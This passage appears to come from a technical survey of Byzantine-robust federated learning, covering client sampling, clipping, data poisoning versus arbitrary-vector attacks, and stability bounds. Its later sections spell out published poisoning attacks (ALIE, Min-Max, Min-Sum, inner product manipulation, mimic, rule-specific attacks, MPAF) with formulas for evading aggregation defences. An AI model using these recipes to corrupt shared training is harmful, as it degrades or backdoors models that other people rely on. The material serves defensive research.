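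The guarantee requires that $2f + 2 \le n$ and that honest clients' data do not differ too much. The server must also clip gradients so that no attacker's is longer than the longest honest one. The error bound contains the term $\sqrt{2f\,\epsilon/\alpha}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average difference between honest clients' losses and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With 4 attackers, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this term is about 9, which is more than the length of many gradients. Parsa and colleagues measured very small values of $\epsilon$.

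Step 4 also creates a bias against honest clients whose data are hard to fit, because they report higher losses and so receive less weight. The cap $t$ limits this effect.

In tests with 200 clients, 40% of whom had trained on false labels, the method reached 70.5% accuracy on small colour photographs. The next best rule, Bulyan, reached 62.2%, but its guarantee holds only when fewer than a quarter of clients are attackers.

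FLTrust, described earlier, needs no guess either, but the server must have a small dataset that it can trust.

### Drawing clients at random

In a system with millions of phones, the server draws a small group for each round. The number of attackers in the group is then random, even if their share of the population never changes. If 20% of a very large population are attackers and the server draws $m$ clients, the probability of drawing exactly $i$ attackers is

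$$\binom{m}{i}\, 0.2^i \, 0.8^{m-i}.$$

With $m = 10$, attackers make up at least half of the group in 3.3% of rounds. No aggregation rule can guarantee anything in such a round, and one such round can be enough to ruin the model.

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* calls this "dynamic participation exposure". A round is exposed if the attackers' share of the participating clients reaches the threshold that the aggregation rule can withstand. If each round is exposed with probability $P$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one exposed round among $W$ is

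$$1 - (1 - P)^W.$$

For the sample of 10 and a threshold of one half, this gives about 96% over 100 rounds. The result approaches 100% as training continues, however small $P$ is. The table compares three sample sizes, again with 20% attackers in the population.

| Clients per round | Expected attackers | Rounds with more attackers than expected | Rounds with at least half attackers | At least one such round in 100 |
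|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 32% | 3.3% | 96% |
| 20 | 4 | 37% | 0.26% | 23% |
| 50 | 10 | 42% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Larger samples make an attacker majority very rare, but the server still cannot safely set $\hat f$ to the expected number of attackers. With 50 clients per round and $\hat f = 10$, this estimate would be too low in 42% of rounds. To keep the risk of even one underestimate in 100 rounds at about 1%, the server has to set $\hat f = 21$.

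The server then overestimates the number of attackers in almost every round. In a round with 10 attackers, the floor on $\kappa$ is $21/(50 - 10 - 21) = 1.1$, compared with 0.33 if the server knew there were 10. With 500 clients per round, an $\hat f$ of about 134 is enough and the floor falls to 0.5. A server that samples clients therefore has to allow for both the attackers and the chance of drawing too many of them.

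### How large must the sample be?

Allouah and colleagues derive a condition on the sample size in their 2024 paper on federated averaging with client sampling. Let $q$ be the accepted risk that the sample contains more than $\hat f$ attackers in any of $T$ rounds. The risk stays below $q$ if $\hat f/m$ lies between the attacker share $f/n$ and one half, and

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(T/q)}{D(\hat f/m,\, f/n)}, \qquad D(a, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

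or if the server simply uses all $n$ clients. The function $D$ measures how unusual a share $a$ is in a sample from a population with share $b$. It is zero if the two are equal, and the probability of drawing a share of $a$ or more is at most $e^{-mD}$.

The condition is awkward to use because $m$ and $\hat f$ appear on both sides. Allouah and colleagues therefore give a sample size from which a suitable $\hat f$ always exists:

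$$m \ge \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/q)}{D(1/2,\, f/n)} \right\rceil + 2.$$

For 20% attackers, 100 rounds and a risk of 1%, $D$ is 0.223 and the formula gives 50 clients. This is more than needed, since an exact calculation shows that 33 are enough. The next table gives the formula's results for other shares of attackers.

| Attackers in the population | Sample size for 100 rounds | Sample size for 10,000 rounds |
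|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 32 |
| 20% | 50 | 71 |
| 30% | 124 | 177 |
| 40% | 522 | 747 |

The required sample grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and it does not depend on the size of the population unless the formula gives a number larger than the population itself. The attacker share has the largest effect, since the required sample grows without limit as the share approaches one half. Systems that draw hundreds of phones per round meet the condition for 20% attackers, but a pilot with ten phones per round does not.

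Allouah and colleagues also prove that the server cannot reduce the sample below the formula's value by more than a constant factor without accepting a greater risk. In their experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them attackers, training over 500 rounds failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients. The formula gives 57, which left a wide safety margin.

Beyond a second, larger threshold, drawing more clients no longer improves the order of the error that attackers cause. With 20% attackers and 100 rounds, this threshold is 161 clients. Drawing more clients can still reduce the error by a constant factor. The floor is 0.5 with 500 clients, compared with 0.33 when the number of attackers is known.

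Sampling also removes the usual remedy for gradient noise. Momentum needs clients that take part in many rounds, and a phone may take part only once. Allouah and colleagues show that local training can partly replace it. If each client takes $K$ small steps before it reports, the lasting error due to attackers is of the order of

$$\frac{\hat f}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + G^2\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $G^2 = 1$, raising the number of local steps $K$ from 1 to 10 lowers the bracket from 5 to 1.4. Changing $K$ does not reduce the $G^2$ term, which comes from differences between clients' data. The gain requires a learning rate that shrinks as $K$ grows, because otherwise the clients' models drift apart. In the experiments, accuracy under the stronger attacks rose as $K$ went from 5 to 35.

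### Limiting the harm of a lost round

A server could also accept that attackers will sometimes be in the majority and limit what they can do in one round. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, do this with clipping. The server keeps an estimate $g$ of the honest gradient, and a typical round goes as follows:

1. The server moves the model by $-\gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate.
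2. It draws a few clients. Each computes its gradient on one batch of data for both the new and the old model, and sends the difference.
3. The server shortens every difference that is longer than $\lambda$, combines them with a robust rule, and adds the result to $g$.

The limit $\lambda$ is proportional to the distance the model has just moved. If the loss is smooth, an honest gradient cannot change much when the model hardly moves, so a large difference is a sign of an attack.

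Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, the model is at 0 and $g$ is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model moves to 0.1, and the true gradient rises from −1 to −0.9. Malinovsky and colleagues set the limit $\lambda$ to twice the curvature times the distance moved, which is 0.2 here. Even if every sampled client is an attacker, the new $g$ lies between −1.2 and −0.8, whereas without the limit the attackers could set it to any value.

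Errors in $g$ persist, however, so the server has to recompute it from time to time. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it draws a larger group of clients, who compute gradients on all their data, and replaces $g$ with a robust aggregate of those gradients. The group is certainly large enough if the aggregation rule would withstand every attacker being in it. For a rule that withstands 40% attackers, that means 10 clients if 4 of 20 are attackers. If 200,000 of a million phones are attackers, it means 500,000, though a random draw would usually be safe with far fewer. The server must know an upper bound on the attackers' share of the population, so clipping does not remove the need for a guess.

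Allouah and colleagues object that the remaining error is proportional to $G^2$ divided by the probability of a large round. If one round in 100 is large, the bound can be 100 times worse than it should be. When clients have identical data, $G$ is zero and the objection does not apply. The clearest experiment of Malinovsky and colleagues covers this case.

In that experiment, 15 honest clients and 5 attackers could all use the entire dataset, and the server drew 4 clients per round. The attackers behaved honestly until they formed a majority of the sample, which happens in about 3.2% of rounds. They then sent the vector that leads back to the starting model. Without clipping, the model stayed near its starting point. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution and needed less total computation than training with all clients in every round.

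Malinovsky and colleagues also propose clipping as an addition to any robust rule. The server clips each vector's difference from the previous aggregate, combines the clipped differences with the robust rule, and adds the result to that aggregate. They have no proof for this version, but in experiments with uneven data and neural networks it did at least as well as the same rules without clipping. None of the rules they tried withstood the shift-back attack without clipping.

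These results qualify a conclusion of Allouah and colleagues, who write that any algorithm with too small a random sample has a "non-negligible probability" of failing to converge. Their proof shows only that the risk of a bad round exceeds the accepted risk $q$. Whether a bad round ruins the model depends on how far one round can move the model.

### Clients that come and go

Sometimes the server cannot choose the sample size because it has to work with whichever clients are connected. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* studies this for networks that include satellites, where clients have only short windows of contact. In its model, each of 200 clients, 30 of them attackers, takes part in a round with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 2%, about four clients take part on average. Suppose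 the server's rule withstands attacker shares below 0.33. In more than 21% of rounds, the attackers' share of the participants is too high for the rule, and the chance of at least one such round in ten is about 90%.

A round with fewer participants can be less exposed than a larger one. With this threshold, one attacker is enough to expose a round of three participants but not a round of four, so the probability of exposure is 39% with three participants and 11% with four. With a single participant, it is 15%.

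An exposed round does not necessarily damage the model. In a simulation with the coordinate-wise median and attackers who flipped the sign of their updates, the squared error of the parameters fell below 0.001 when clients took part 30% of the time, but stayed around 0.01 when they took part 3% of the time. The simulation probably understates the risk, because attackers in the majority could have done much more damage by sending huge vectors.

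The paper tests two remedies. If the server skips every round with fewer than eight participants, the error falls smoothly but training slows down, because it skips most rounds. If it instead collects updates over several time slots until it has eight updates, training is about as fast as before and the error stays low.

However, eight participants provide weak protection. If 15% of clients are attackers, they make up at least half of a group of eight in about 2% of rounds, so at least one such round is likely within 100 rounds. For the simulation's 300 rounds and a 1% risk, the formula of Allouah and colleagues gives a minimum of 37 participants.

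All of these calculations assume that attackers take part as often as honest clients. If attackers take part with probability $p_B$ and honest clients with probability $p_H$, the expected share of attackers among the participants is roughly

$$\frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B + (n-f)\,p_H}.$$

With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the attackers' share of participants rises from 20% to 33% if they take part twice as often as honest clients. If attackers are always connected and honest clients are connected 10% of the time, the share is 71%. A larger sample does not help in these cases, because it has the same skewed composition. Attackers can also save their updates for rounds with few participants, which they may be able to predict from a satellite's orbit. Satellite contact also makes successive rounds resemble each other, so the formula for $W$ rounds, which treats them as independent, may give a result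 that is too high or too low.

The paper proposes that the server track how often each client takes part and cap the weight of clients that take part unusually often. This would help against attackers who are always connected, but it would not stop those who take part at an ordinary rate and choose rounds with few honest clients.

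## Do arbitrary vectors do more harm than poisoned training data?

In the worst case, an attacker who can only change its training data can raise the honest clients' loss as much as one who can send any vector, up to constant factors. Arbitrary vectors can hurt a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can, at least when a third or more of the clients are attackers. If attackers can only change labels, the plain average sometimes does better than any robust rule.

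A client with poisoned data computes its update as prescribed, and the result is a vector that a Byzantine client could also have sent. Every guarantee against Byzantine clients therefore covers data poisoning too. How close data poisoning comes to doing as much harm as arbitrary vectors depends on which vectors false data can produce. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, an attacker can produce any gradient $g$ by claiming the data point $a = w - g$. But if no example can have a gradient longer than 1, and 16 of 20 clients send 1, the other 4 can lower the mean only to 0.6 by sending −1, whereas arbitrary vectors could lower it to −5. An attacker who has to fix its data before training is also more limited, because $w$ changes in every round and the attacker cannot choose a new $g$ each time.

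### The worst case needs only false data

Invented data were enough for the attackers in the earlier example of five clients against five and in the proof of the breakdown point $1/(2+B^2)$. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compare the two attackers directly. They assume smooth losses whose squared gradient is at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss, which covers strongly convex losses and some others. Honest clients draw a fresh example in every round, and the spread of their full gradients is at most $G^2$. Under data poisoning, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

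$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}.$$

The trimmed mean with client momentum reaches this order even against arbitrary vectors, as long as attackers stay clearly below one half.

But the constants are far apart. With 4 attackers among 20 clients and $\mu = 1$, the guarantee against arbitrary vectors limits the excess loss to $12\,G^2$ after many rounds. For attackers who only invent data, the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues is $0.042\,G^2$. The two bounds therefore allow arbitrary vectors to do up to almost 300 times as much harm as invented data in this case.

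False data also slow training as much as arbitrary vectors do. With noisy gradients, the number of rounds grows in proportion to $(1+f)/n$, which also appears in the momentum bound of Karimireddy and colleagues. The guarantee against arbitrary vectors has an additional factor for how unevenly the loss curves, which Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture is unavoidable.

The harm also depends on whether an attacker concentrates its false data. If an attacker that can corrupt a fifth of all examples takes over 4 of 20 clients, the unavoidable error is of the order of $0.2\,G^2/\mu$. If it instead corrupts a fifth of the examples at every client, the error is of the order of $0.2\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients of a client's honest examples. Taking over whole clients is therefore worse if gradients vary more between clients than between the examples within a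 client.

### Turning a vector into a dataset

These bounds compare worst cases and do not show whether an attacker can copy a particular vector attack with data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can in personalised federated learning. There, each client $i$ trains its own model $\theta_i$, and a penalty such as $\lambda\|w-\theta_i\|^2$ ties it to a shared model $w$. Clients send the gradient of the penalty, $2\lambda(w-\theta_i)$, and the server sums them. By the theorem, if one attacker can steer $w$ to a target model by sending vectors, it can also bring $w$ as close as it likes to that target with a suitable dataset, and vice versa.

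Suppose $\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$, 19 honest clients have so much data that their models stay at 1, and the attacker wants $w = -5$. The conversion has two steps:

1. At $w = -5$, each honest client sends −6, which makes −114 in total. To hold the model there, the attacker's vectors must settle at 114. A client whose own model is −119 sends exactly that.
2. The attacker invents many examples, labels them as a model with the parameter −119 would, and then trains as prescribed. Its own model ends up close to −119.

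The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and an attack whose vectors converge. It also requires that every client that supplies enough data end up with the model its data describe, a property Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for linear and logistic regression. The theorem assumes that the server sums the gradients, so it does not cover robust aggregation rules.

The attack may need little data. In linear regression with the squared penalty, a single example is enough. However, its input grows with the number of clients and its label with the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. On handwritten digits, 2,000 invented examples were effective against 60,000 honest ones when the attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with the plain distance, which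 caps the length of each client's gradient, even the version of the attack that sends vectors failed.

Deep networks fall outside the theorem because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so no dataset singles out one set of parameters. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier therefore tested the conversion by experiment in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024). Their attacker knows the current model and the aggregation rule but cannot see the honest examples, so it estimates the honest gradients from its own dataset. At every training step, it computes a harmful gradient and adjusts the pixels of some images to bring their gradients as close to it as possible. An exact match may not exist, since a small colour photograph has only 3,072 pixel values and the network has many more parameters.

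Poisoned images were sometimes as destructive as arbitrary vectors. With plain averaging and 1% poisoned images, an attack that shifts the gradient by a multiple of its standard deviation made three of four training runs collapse. Two other attacks ruined the model when the attacker sent vectors, but their image versions slowed training only slightly at 1%. A model trained with MultiKrum, set to withstand 10% attackers, lost much of its accuracy with 5% poisoned images.

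With Adam, a training method that rescales the gradients, poisoned images never ruined the model. At 20% poisoned images, the best accuracy was still 61% to 63%, compared with 67% without an attack, though reaching it took 17 to 34 passes over the data instead of 4. Arbitrary vectors reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, even at a share of 1%.

Bareilles and colleagues write only that the 2022 theorem and these experiments "suggest equivalences". The attacker in the experiments also made new images at every step, which gives it much of a Byzantine client's freedom. An attacker who must commit to a dataset before training cannot change its images this way.

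### Performance on new data

A model can fit the clients' training data well and still do badly on new examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap for clients with fixed datasets and finds that arbitrary vectors and poisoned training data affect it differently.

The analysis uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model depends on any single training example. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if replacing one honest example changes the model's expected loss on any example by at most $\varepsilon$. The average difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the honest training data is then also at most $\varepsilon$, because a model that did much better on its training examples than on new ones would have to depend on those particular examples.

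The server in their analysis uses SMEA, a rule that looks at every group of $n-f$ vectors, finds the group that varies least in its most variable direction, and averages it. Suppose the loss is convex, no example has a gradient longer than $C$, each client has $N$ examples, and training runs for $T$ rounds with learning rate $\eta$. Under data poisoning, the best possible $\varepsilon$ is of the order of

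$$\eta C^2 T\left(\frac{f}{n-f} + \frac{1}{(n-f)N}\right).$$

Against arbitrary vectors, if at least a third of the clients are attackers, it is at least of the order of

$$\eta C^2 T\left(\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} + \frac{1}{(n-f)N}\right).$$

More data per client shrinks only the second term in each formula. With 7 attackers among 20 clients and 1,000 examples per client, that term is already below 0.0001, so the result depends almost entirely on the attackers' term. The table lists the attackers' term for 20 clients, without constant factors.

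| Attackers among 20 | Poisoned data | Arbitrary vectors, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | no lower bound proved |
| 7 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 2.12 |

False data cause instability because changing a single example can change which group the rule selects. Suppose three clients, one of them poisoned, send 0, −1 and 0.99. The closest pair is 0 and 0.99, so the rule returns their average, 0.495. If the client that sent 0 has ten examples and one of them changes from 0 to −1, that client sends −0.1 instead. The closest pair is now −0.1 and −1, so the rule returns −0.55 and moves the model in the opposite direction.

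Arbitrary vectors can increase the effect of changing one training example. Suppose 5 of 15 clients are attackers, and the aggregation rule averages the ten vectors with the lowest variance. No honest gradient can exceed 1. Five honest clients send 1, the other five send −1, and the attackers send 2. The attackers and the five clients that sent 1 have a variance of 0.25, while the ten honest clients have a variance of 1, so the rule picks the mixed group and returns 1.5. If one example at an honest client then changes, the attackers can notice the difference in that client's vector and start sending an enormous number. The rule then drops them and returns about 0. Clients with poisoned data could not have sent 2, and they could not have switched attacks because they fixed their data before training.

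The construction needs at least a third of the clients to be attackers, because there must be at least half as many attackers as honest clients. With fewer, the attackers cannot replace the half of the honest clients that the rule discards.

Stability gives only an upper limit on the gap between training data and new data, so less stability does not have to mean worse performance. Boudou and colleagues therefore construct a problem with one example per client in which the gap equals the instability divided by $4(n-f)$. From a third of attackers upwards, the same honest data and the same loss serve as the worst case for both attackers. The error under arbitrary vectors then exceeds the error under the worst data poisoning by a factor that grows at least in proportion to

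$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}.$$

This expression is 2 at one third and about 16 for 499 attackers among 1,000 clients.

They also checked the result numerically on this constructed problem, with 15 clients, 1 to 7 attackers and 5 passes over the data. The error under optimal poisoning closely matched the theoretical value, which is 0.15 for 5 attackers. Arbitrary vectors produced a clearly larger error for every number of attackers, including 1 to 4, where the lower bound does not apply. It is not known whether the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of clients are attackers, the range in which most operators would hope to stay. The lower bound for arbitrary vectors is specific to SMEA, so another aggregation rule might narrow the gap.

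These results are consistent with the matching rates for the honest loss. That loss depends on the error in each step's direction, and poisoned data can cause an error of the same order as arbitrary vectors can. Stability depends on how far two training runs drift apart, and poisoned updates limit this drift because they are still gradients of a well-behaved loss. The 2024 analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues also gives clients fresh examples in every round, so their models never reuse a fixed training set.

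### When the plain average beats robust rules

Some attackers can change only the labels of their data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users who mark spam as legitimate to mislead an organisation's spam filter. In a classifier without hidden layers, the gradient for an example is at most twice as long as the input, whatever the label, so a false label cannot produce a huge vector.

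Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average. For honest clients, the limit on this distance is again $G_{\max}$. With client momentum, the squared gradient that remains after many rounds is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2 A^2 \;\text{ for the plain average,}\qquad \rho^2\,G_{\max}^2 \;\text{ for a robust rule.}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rule's worst error divided by the distance of the furthest honest vector from the honest mean. It is at least the smaller of $f/(n-2f)$ and 1. If $A$ and $G_{\max}$ are equal and 20% of clients are attackers, the average's error is $0.04A^2$ and the best robust rule's guarantee is $0.11A^2$. At 40%, they are $0.16A^2$ and $A^2$. Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the average's error when $A$ is at most about as large as $G_{\max}$. Their bound for the average holds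 even when most clients are attackers. The limit of one half does not apply, because it requires attackers who can send vectors arbitrarily far from the honest ones.

$A$ and $G_{\max}$ are similar in size when the data are very heterogeneous, for instance when each client holds a single class. When clients hold similar data, $G_{\max}$ is small but $A$ is not, so robust rules have the advantage.

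The experiments follow this pattern. Ten clients, one with flipped labels, trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. When the images were spread evenly at random across the clients, the plain average did clearly worse than the robust rules on a classifier without hidden layers, but about as well on neural networks. When each client held one class, the average did best in every test, but all rules fell well short of the accuracy without an attack. The poisoned client then held the only images of its class, so no rule could learn that class correctly. A robust rule can also lose other classes by treating honest clients as outliers.

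This seems to conflict with the 2,000 invented digits that were effective against a sum of gradients, but clients send different things in the two settings. In the personalised setting, a client trains its own model on as many false examples as it likes, and that model can move very far from the others. In Peng and colleagues' setting, clients send averages of gradients, which stay bounded however many labels are false. Their condition also fails in regression, where a label can be any number and one extreme value can produce an enormous gradient.

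### Which attacker to plan for

Clients that control their own software can send any vector, and a server that assumes only data poisoning has no guarantee when that assumption fails. Planning for arbitrary vectors also adds little to the worst-case order of the honest loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore conclude that defending against Byzantine clients is not excessive, even if data poisoning is the realistic threat. The results on label poisoning qualify this conclusion, because a robust rule can be less accurate than averaging on heterogeneous data.

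A server can also limit attackers to poisoning their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show, without revealing its data, that the data lie in a permitted range and that its update follows from a dataset it committed to earlier. Such proofs would rule out both the oversized vectors and the sudden switch in the example with 15 clients. They cannot show that the data are true, so the server still needs an aggregation rule that tolerates false data. The plain average may be enough if the permitted range keeps gradients short and clients' data differ strongly. If the clients' data are similar, a robust rule is safer.

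## Which vectors do attackers send in experiments?

No experiment can try every vector, so researchers test defences against a short list of published attacks. Much of the list still dates from 2019 to 2021. The experiments in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) use label flipping, A Little Is Enough, mimic, Min-Max and Min-Sum. Those in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* use A Little Is Enough, mimic, inner product manipulation and a bit-flip attack.

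Many of these vectors fit a form that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, use for all their attacks:

$$u = \bar g + \gamma\,p.$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of the honest gradients that the attacker knows, $p$ is a harmful direction, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the push.

### Noise, flipped signs and false labels

The simplest attacks need only information available on the attacker's own device. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) tests attacks that send a vector of normally distributed random numbers, the attacker's honest gradient $g$ with such numbers added, or the flipped gradient $-g$.

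Li and colleagues use noise with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the random part largely cancels over many rounds, but the mean of 0.1 shifts every parameter of the plain average by 0.02 each round.

Sign flipping alone slows training but cannot reverse the direction of the plain average while attackers are a minority. When clients take several local steps, as in FedAvg, Li and colleagues flip the sign at every step, so the attacker's local training increases the loss instead of reducing it. A scaling attack sends $-\lambda g$ with $\lambda > 1$. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the average reverses direction once $\lambda$ exceeds 4. A rule that discards distant vectors stops attacks with a large $\lambda$.

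Label flipping is the usual baseline for attackers who can change only their data. Li and colleagues replace the label $l$ with $L - l - 1$, where $L$ is the number of classes, so a handwritten 0 gets the label 9 and a 1 gets the label 8.

### Staying within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, attacked the assumption that an attacker has to change some parameters a lot to do harm. Their attack, often shortened to ALIE or LIE, shifts every parameter $j$ by a small multiple of the standard deviation $s_j$ of the honest values:

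$$u_j = \bar g_j + z\,s_j.$$

The factor $z$ comes from a calculation about the median. To control it, the attackers need a majority on their side, which means $k = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$ honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out than theirs. Baruch and colleagues choose the largest $z$ for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. In their example, 24 of 50 clients are attackers, so $k$ is 2, the fraction is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75.

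With 20 clients and 4 attackers, $k$ is 7, and the formula as printed gives $\Phi(z) < 0.65$ and a $z$ of about 0.39. But the formula divides by all 20 clients, and only the 16 honest ones have normally distributed values. Typically, only five or six of those values lie beyond attackers placed at 0.39 standard deviations, fewer than the 7 needed. For 7 of the 16 to lie beyond the attackers, $\Phi(z)$ has to be 9/16, which makes $z$ about 0.16. The 10th and 11th largest values then both belong to attackers, so the median equals their value.

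Against some rules, an enormous number does more damage than a shift of 0.16 standard deviations. It moves the median by about 0.32 standard deviations. It moves the trimmed mean by about 0.40, compared with only 0.05 for ALIE, because the server drops the four enormous values together with the four lowest honest ones. But attackers can use the small shift without knowing the rule. The same vector stays close to the honest average, so it also gets past Krum, which would discard an enormous one.

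The attackers do not need to see the honest clients' gradients either. Baruch and colleagues estimate their mean and standard deviation from gradients that the attackers' own devices compute honestly, which works if all clients draw data from the same distribution. They use the same range of shifts to plant backdoors.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr criticise ALIE's shifts as far too small. Their Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks use the largest strength $\gamma$ that keeps the vector as close to the honest vectors as these are to one another. For Min-Max, the condition is

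$$\max_i \|u - g_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|g_i - g_j\|,$$

so the attackers' vector may be no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances:

$$\sum_i \|u - g_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|g_i - g_j\|^2.$$

All attackers send the same vector. For the direction $p$, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three choices:

- the opposite of the average honest gradient, scaled to length 1;
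- the negative standard deviation of each parameter, which puts the largest changes where honest clients differ most;
- the negative sign of each entry of the average, which changes every parameter by the same amount.

Suppose 16 honest clients train a large model and their gradients differ only by independent noise of length $\sigma$. ALIE with $z = 0.16$ moves the attackers' vector $0.16\,\sigma$ away from the honest average. Min-Sum allows about $0.97\,\sigma$ and Min-Max about $1.03\,\sigma$, roughly six times as far. Min-Sum's condition is stricter than Min-Max's, and the gap between the two widens if a few honest vectors lie unusually far from the rest.

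Min-Max and Min-Sum also work without knowledge of the aggregation rule. Attackers who cannot see other clients' gradients use those from their own devices, as in ALIE. Both attacks show that a vector can be harmful even if it is as close to the honest vectors as they are to one another.

### Pushing against the gradient

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) made a different criticism of robust rules. Most proofs limited the distance between the server's result and the honest mean, but gradient descent needs a result that points in roughly the right direction. If the inner product of the result and the true gradient is negative, the step raises the loss.

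In one example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five numbers is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

In the attack itself, inner product manipulation (IPM), every attacker sends

$$u = -\epsilon\,\bar g,$$

which requires knowledge of the honest mean. The best $\epsilon$ depends on the rule. A large $\epsilon$ defeats the coordinate-wise median because it puts all the attackers' values on one side of the honest ones. The median then becomes one of the lower honest values, which may have the wrong sign. Krum would discard such a vector, but it can pick one with a small $\epsilon$. In the example with independent noise, 4 attackers among 20 clients and $\epsilon = 0.5$, Krum returns the attackers' vector once the noise is about 1.2 times as long as the true gradient.

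The published proofs concern attackers who are almost a majority. For the median, Xie and colleagues assume that honest clients outnumber attackers by one. The expected median then has the wrong sign if the true gradient is below $s/\sqrt{n-f-1}$ in every parameter, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, gradients below $0.29\,s$ are at risk whatever the shape of the noise, and gradients up to about $1.7\,s$ are at risk if it is normal. With 4 attackers among 20, the limit for normal noise is only about $0.32\,s$, so the attack starts to reverse the median much later in training, when the gradient has become small. For Krum, the proof assumes three more honest clients than attackers, and with $\epsilon = 0.5$ it requires more than 52 honest clients.

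Against the plain average, a small $\epsilon$ does little. Li and colleagues calculate that the average is $1 - \frac{f}{n}(1+\epsilon)$ times the honest mean. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, this factor is 0.7 for $\epsilon = 0.5$ and −19.2 for $\epsilon = 100$, the two values they tested. The weaker attack therefore only slows training on a server with no defence, but it can reverse the direction of the model's update on a server that uses Krum.

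### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack, from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, all attackers send an exact copy of the same honest client's vector. This violates the assumption that attackers' vectors differ from honest ones, so no rule can filter out the copies without also rejecting an honest vector.

Attackers who copy an honest client do damage by giving that client's data too much weight. Suppose 8 honest clients send 1 and 8 send −1, so the honest mean is 0. If 4 attackers copy a client that sends 1, the median becomes 1, while the plain average moves only to 0.2. When clients hold similar data, the choice of which one to copy has little effect. In a test with 5 attackers among 25 clients, Krum lost more than half of its accuracy when clients held different data and almost none when they held similar data.

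The attackers have to see one honest client's vector in every round. If they cannot, they could compute an honest gradient on one of their own four devices and send it from all of them, which would have nearly the same effect.

### Attacks built for one rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search for the vector that does the most damage under that rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, formulated this as an optimisation problem and applied it to four robust methods. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's summary, the attack on Krum sends

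$$u = \bar g - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g).$$

The attackers start with an initial $\gamma$ and halve it until Krum picks their vector. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark, they add more copies of the vector if the search fails. Copies help because they count as each other's nearest neighbours in Krum's score. For the trimmed mean and the median, Fang and colleagues construct each parameter's value from the honest values the attackers know.

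Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define a separate attack objective for each aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attackers look for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still picks their vector. MultiKrum averages several vectors, so the attackers look for the largest $\gamma$ at which it keeps all of theirs, which leaves less room for honest ones. Against the trimmed mean and the median, they maximise the distance between the server's result and the honest average.

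Even a crude attack can work if the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues had proposed defences in which the server aggregates twice for each client, once with that client's vector and once without, and removes the clients whose vectors harm the resulting model most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that if the underlying rule is MultiKrum and 4 of 20 clients send enormous vectors, the server accepts some of those vectors. MultiKrum discards the enormous vectors in every comparison, so leaving out any single attacker changes the result about as little as leaving out an honest client, and all clients get nearly the same score.

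### Attacks that span rounds or need no honest vectors

Some attacks require only the shared model, which the server sends to every client. MPAF, as *PoisonedFL* (2024) describes it, uses the magnified difference between the current model $w_t$ and a random model $w'$:

$$u = \lambda\,(w' - w_t).$$

If $w_t$ is 1, $w'$ is −5 and $\lambda$ is 10, each attacker sends −60. MPAF was designed for fake clients, which an attacker creates in software and which have no honest data to compute a gradient from.

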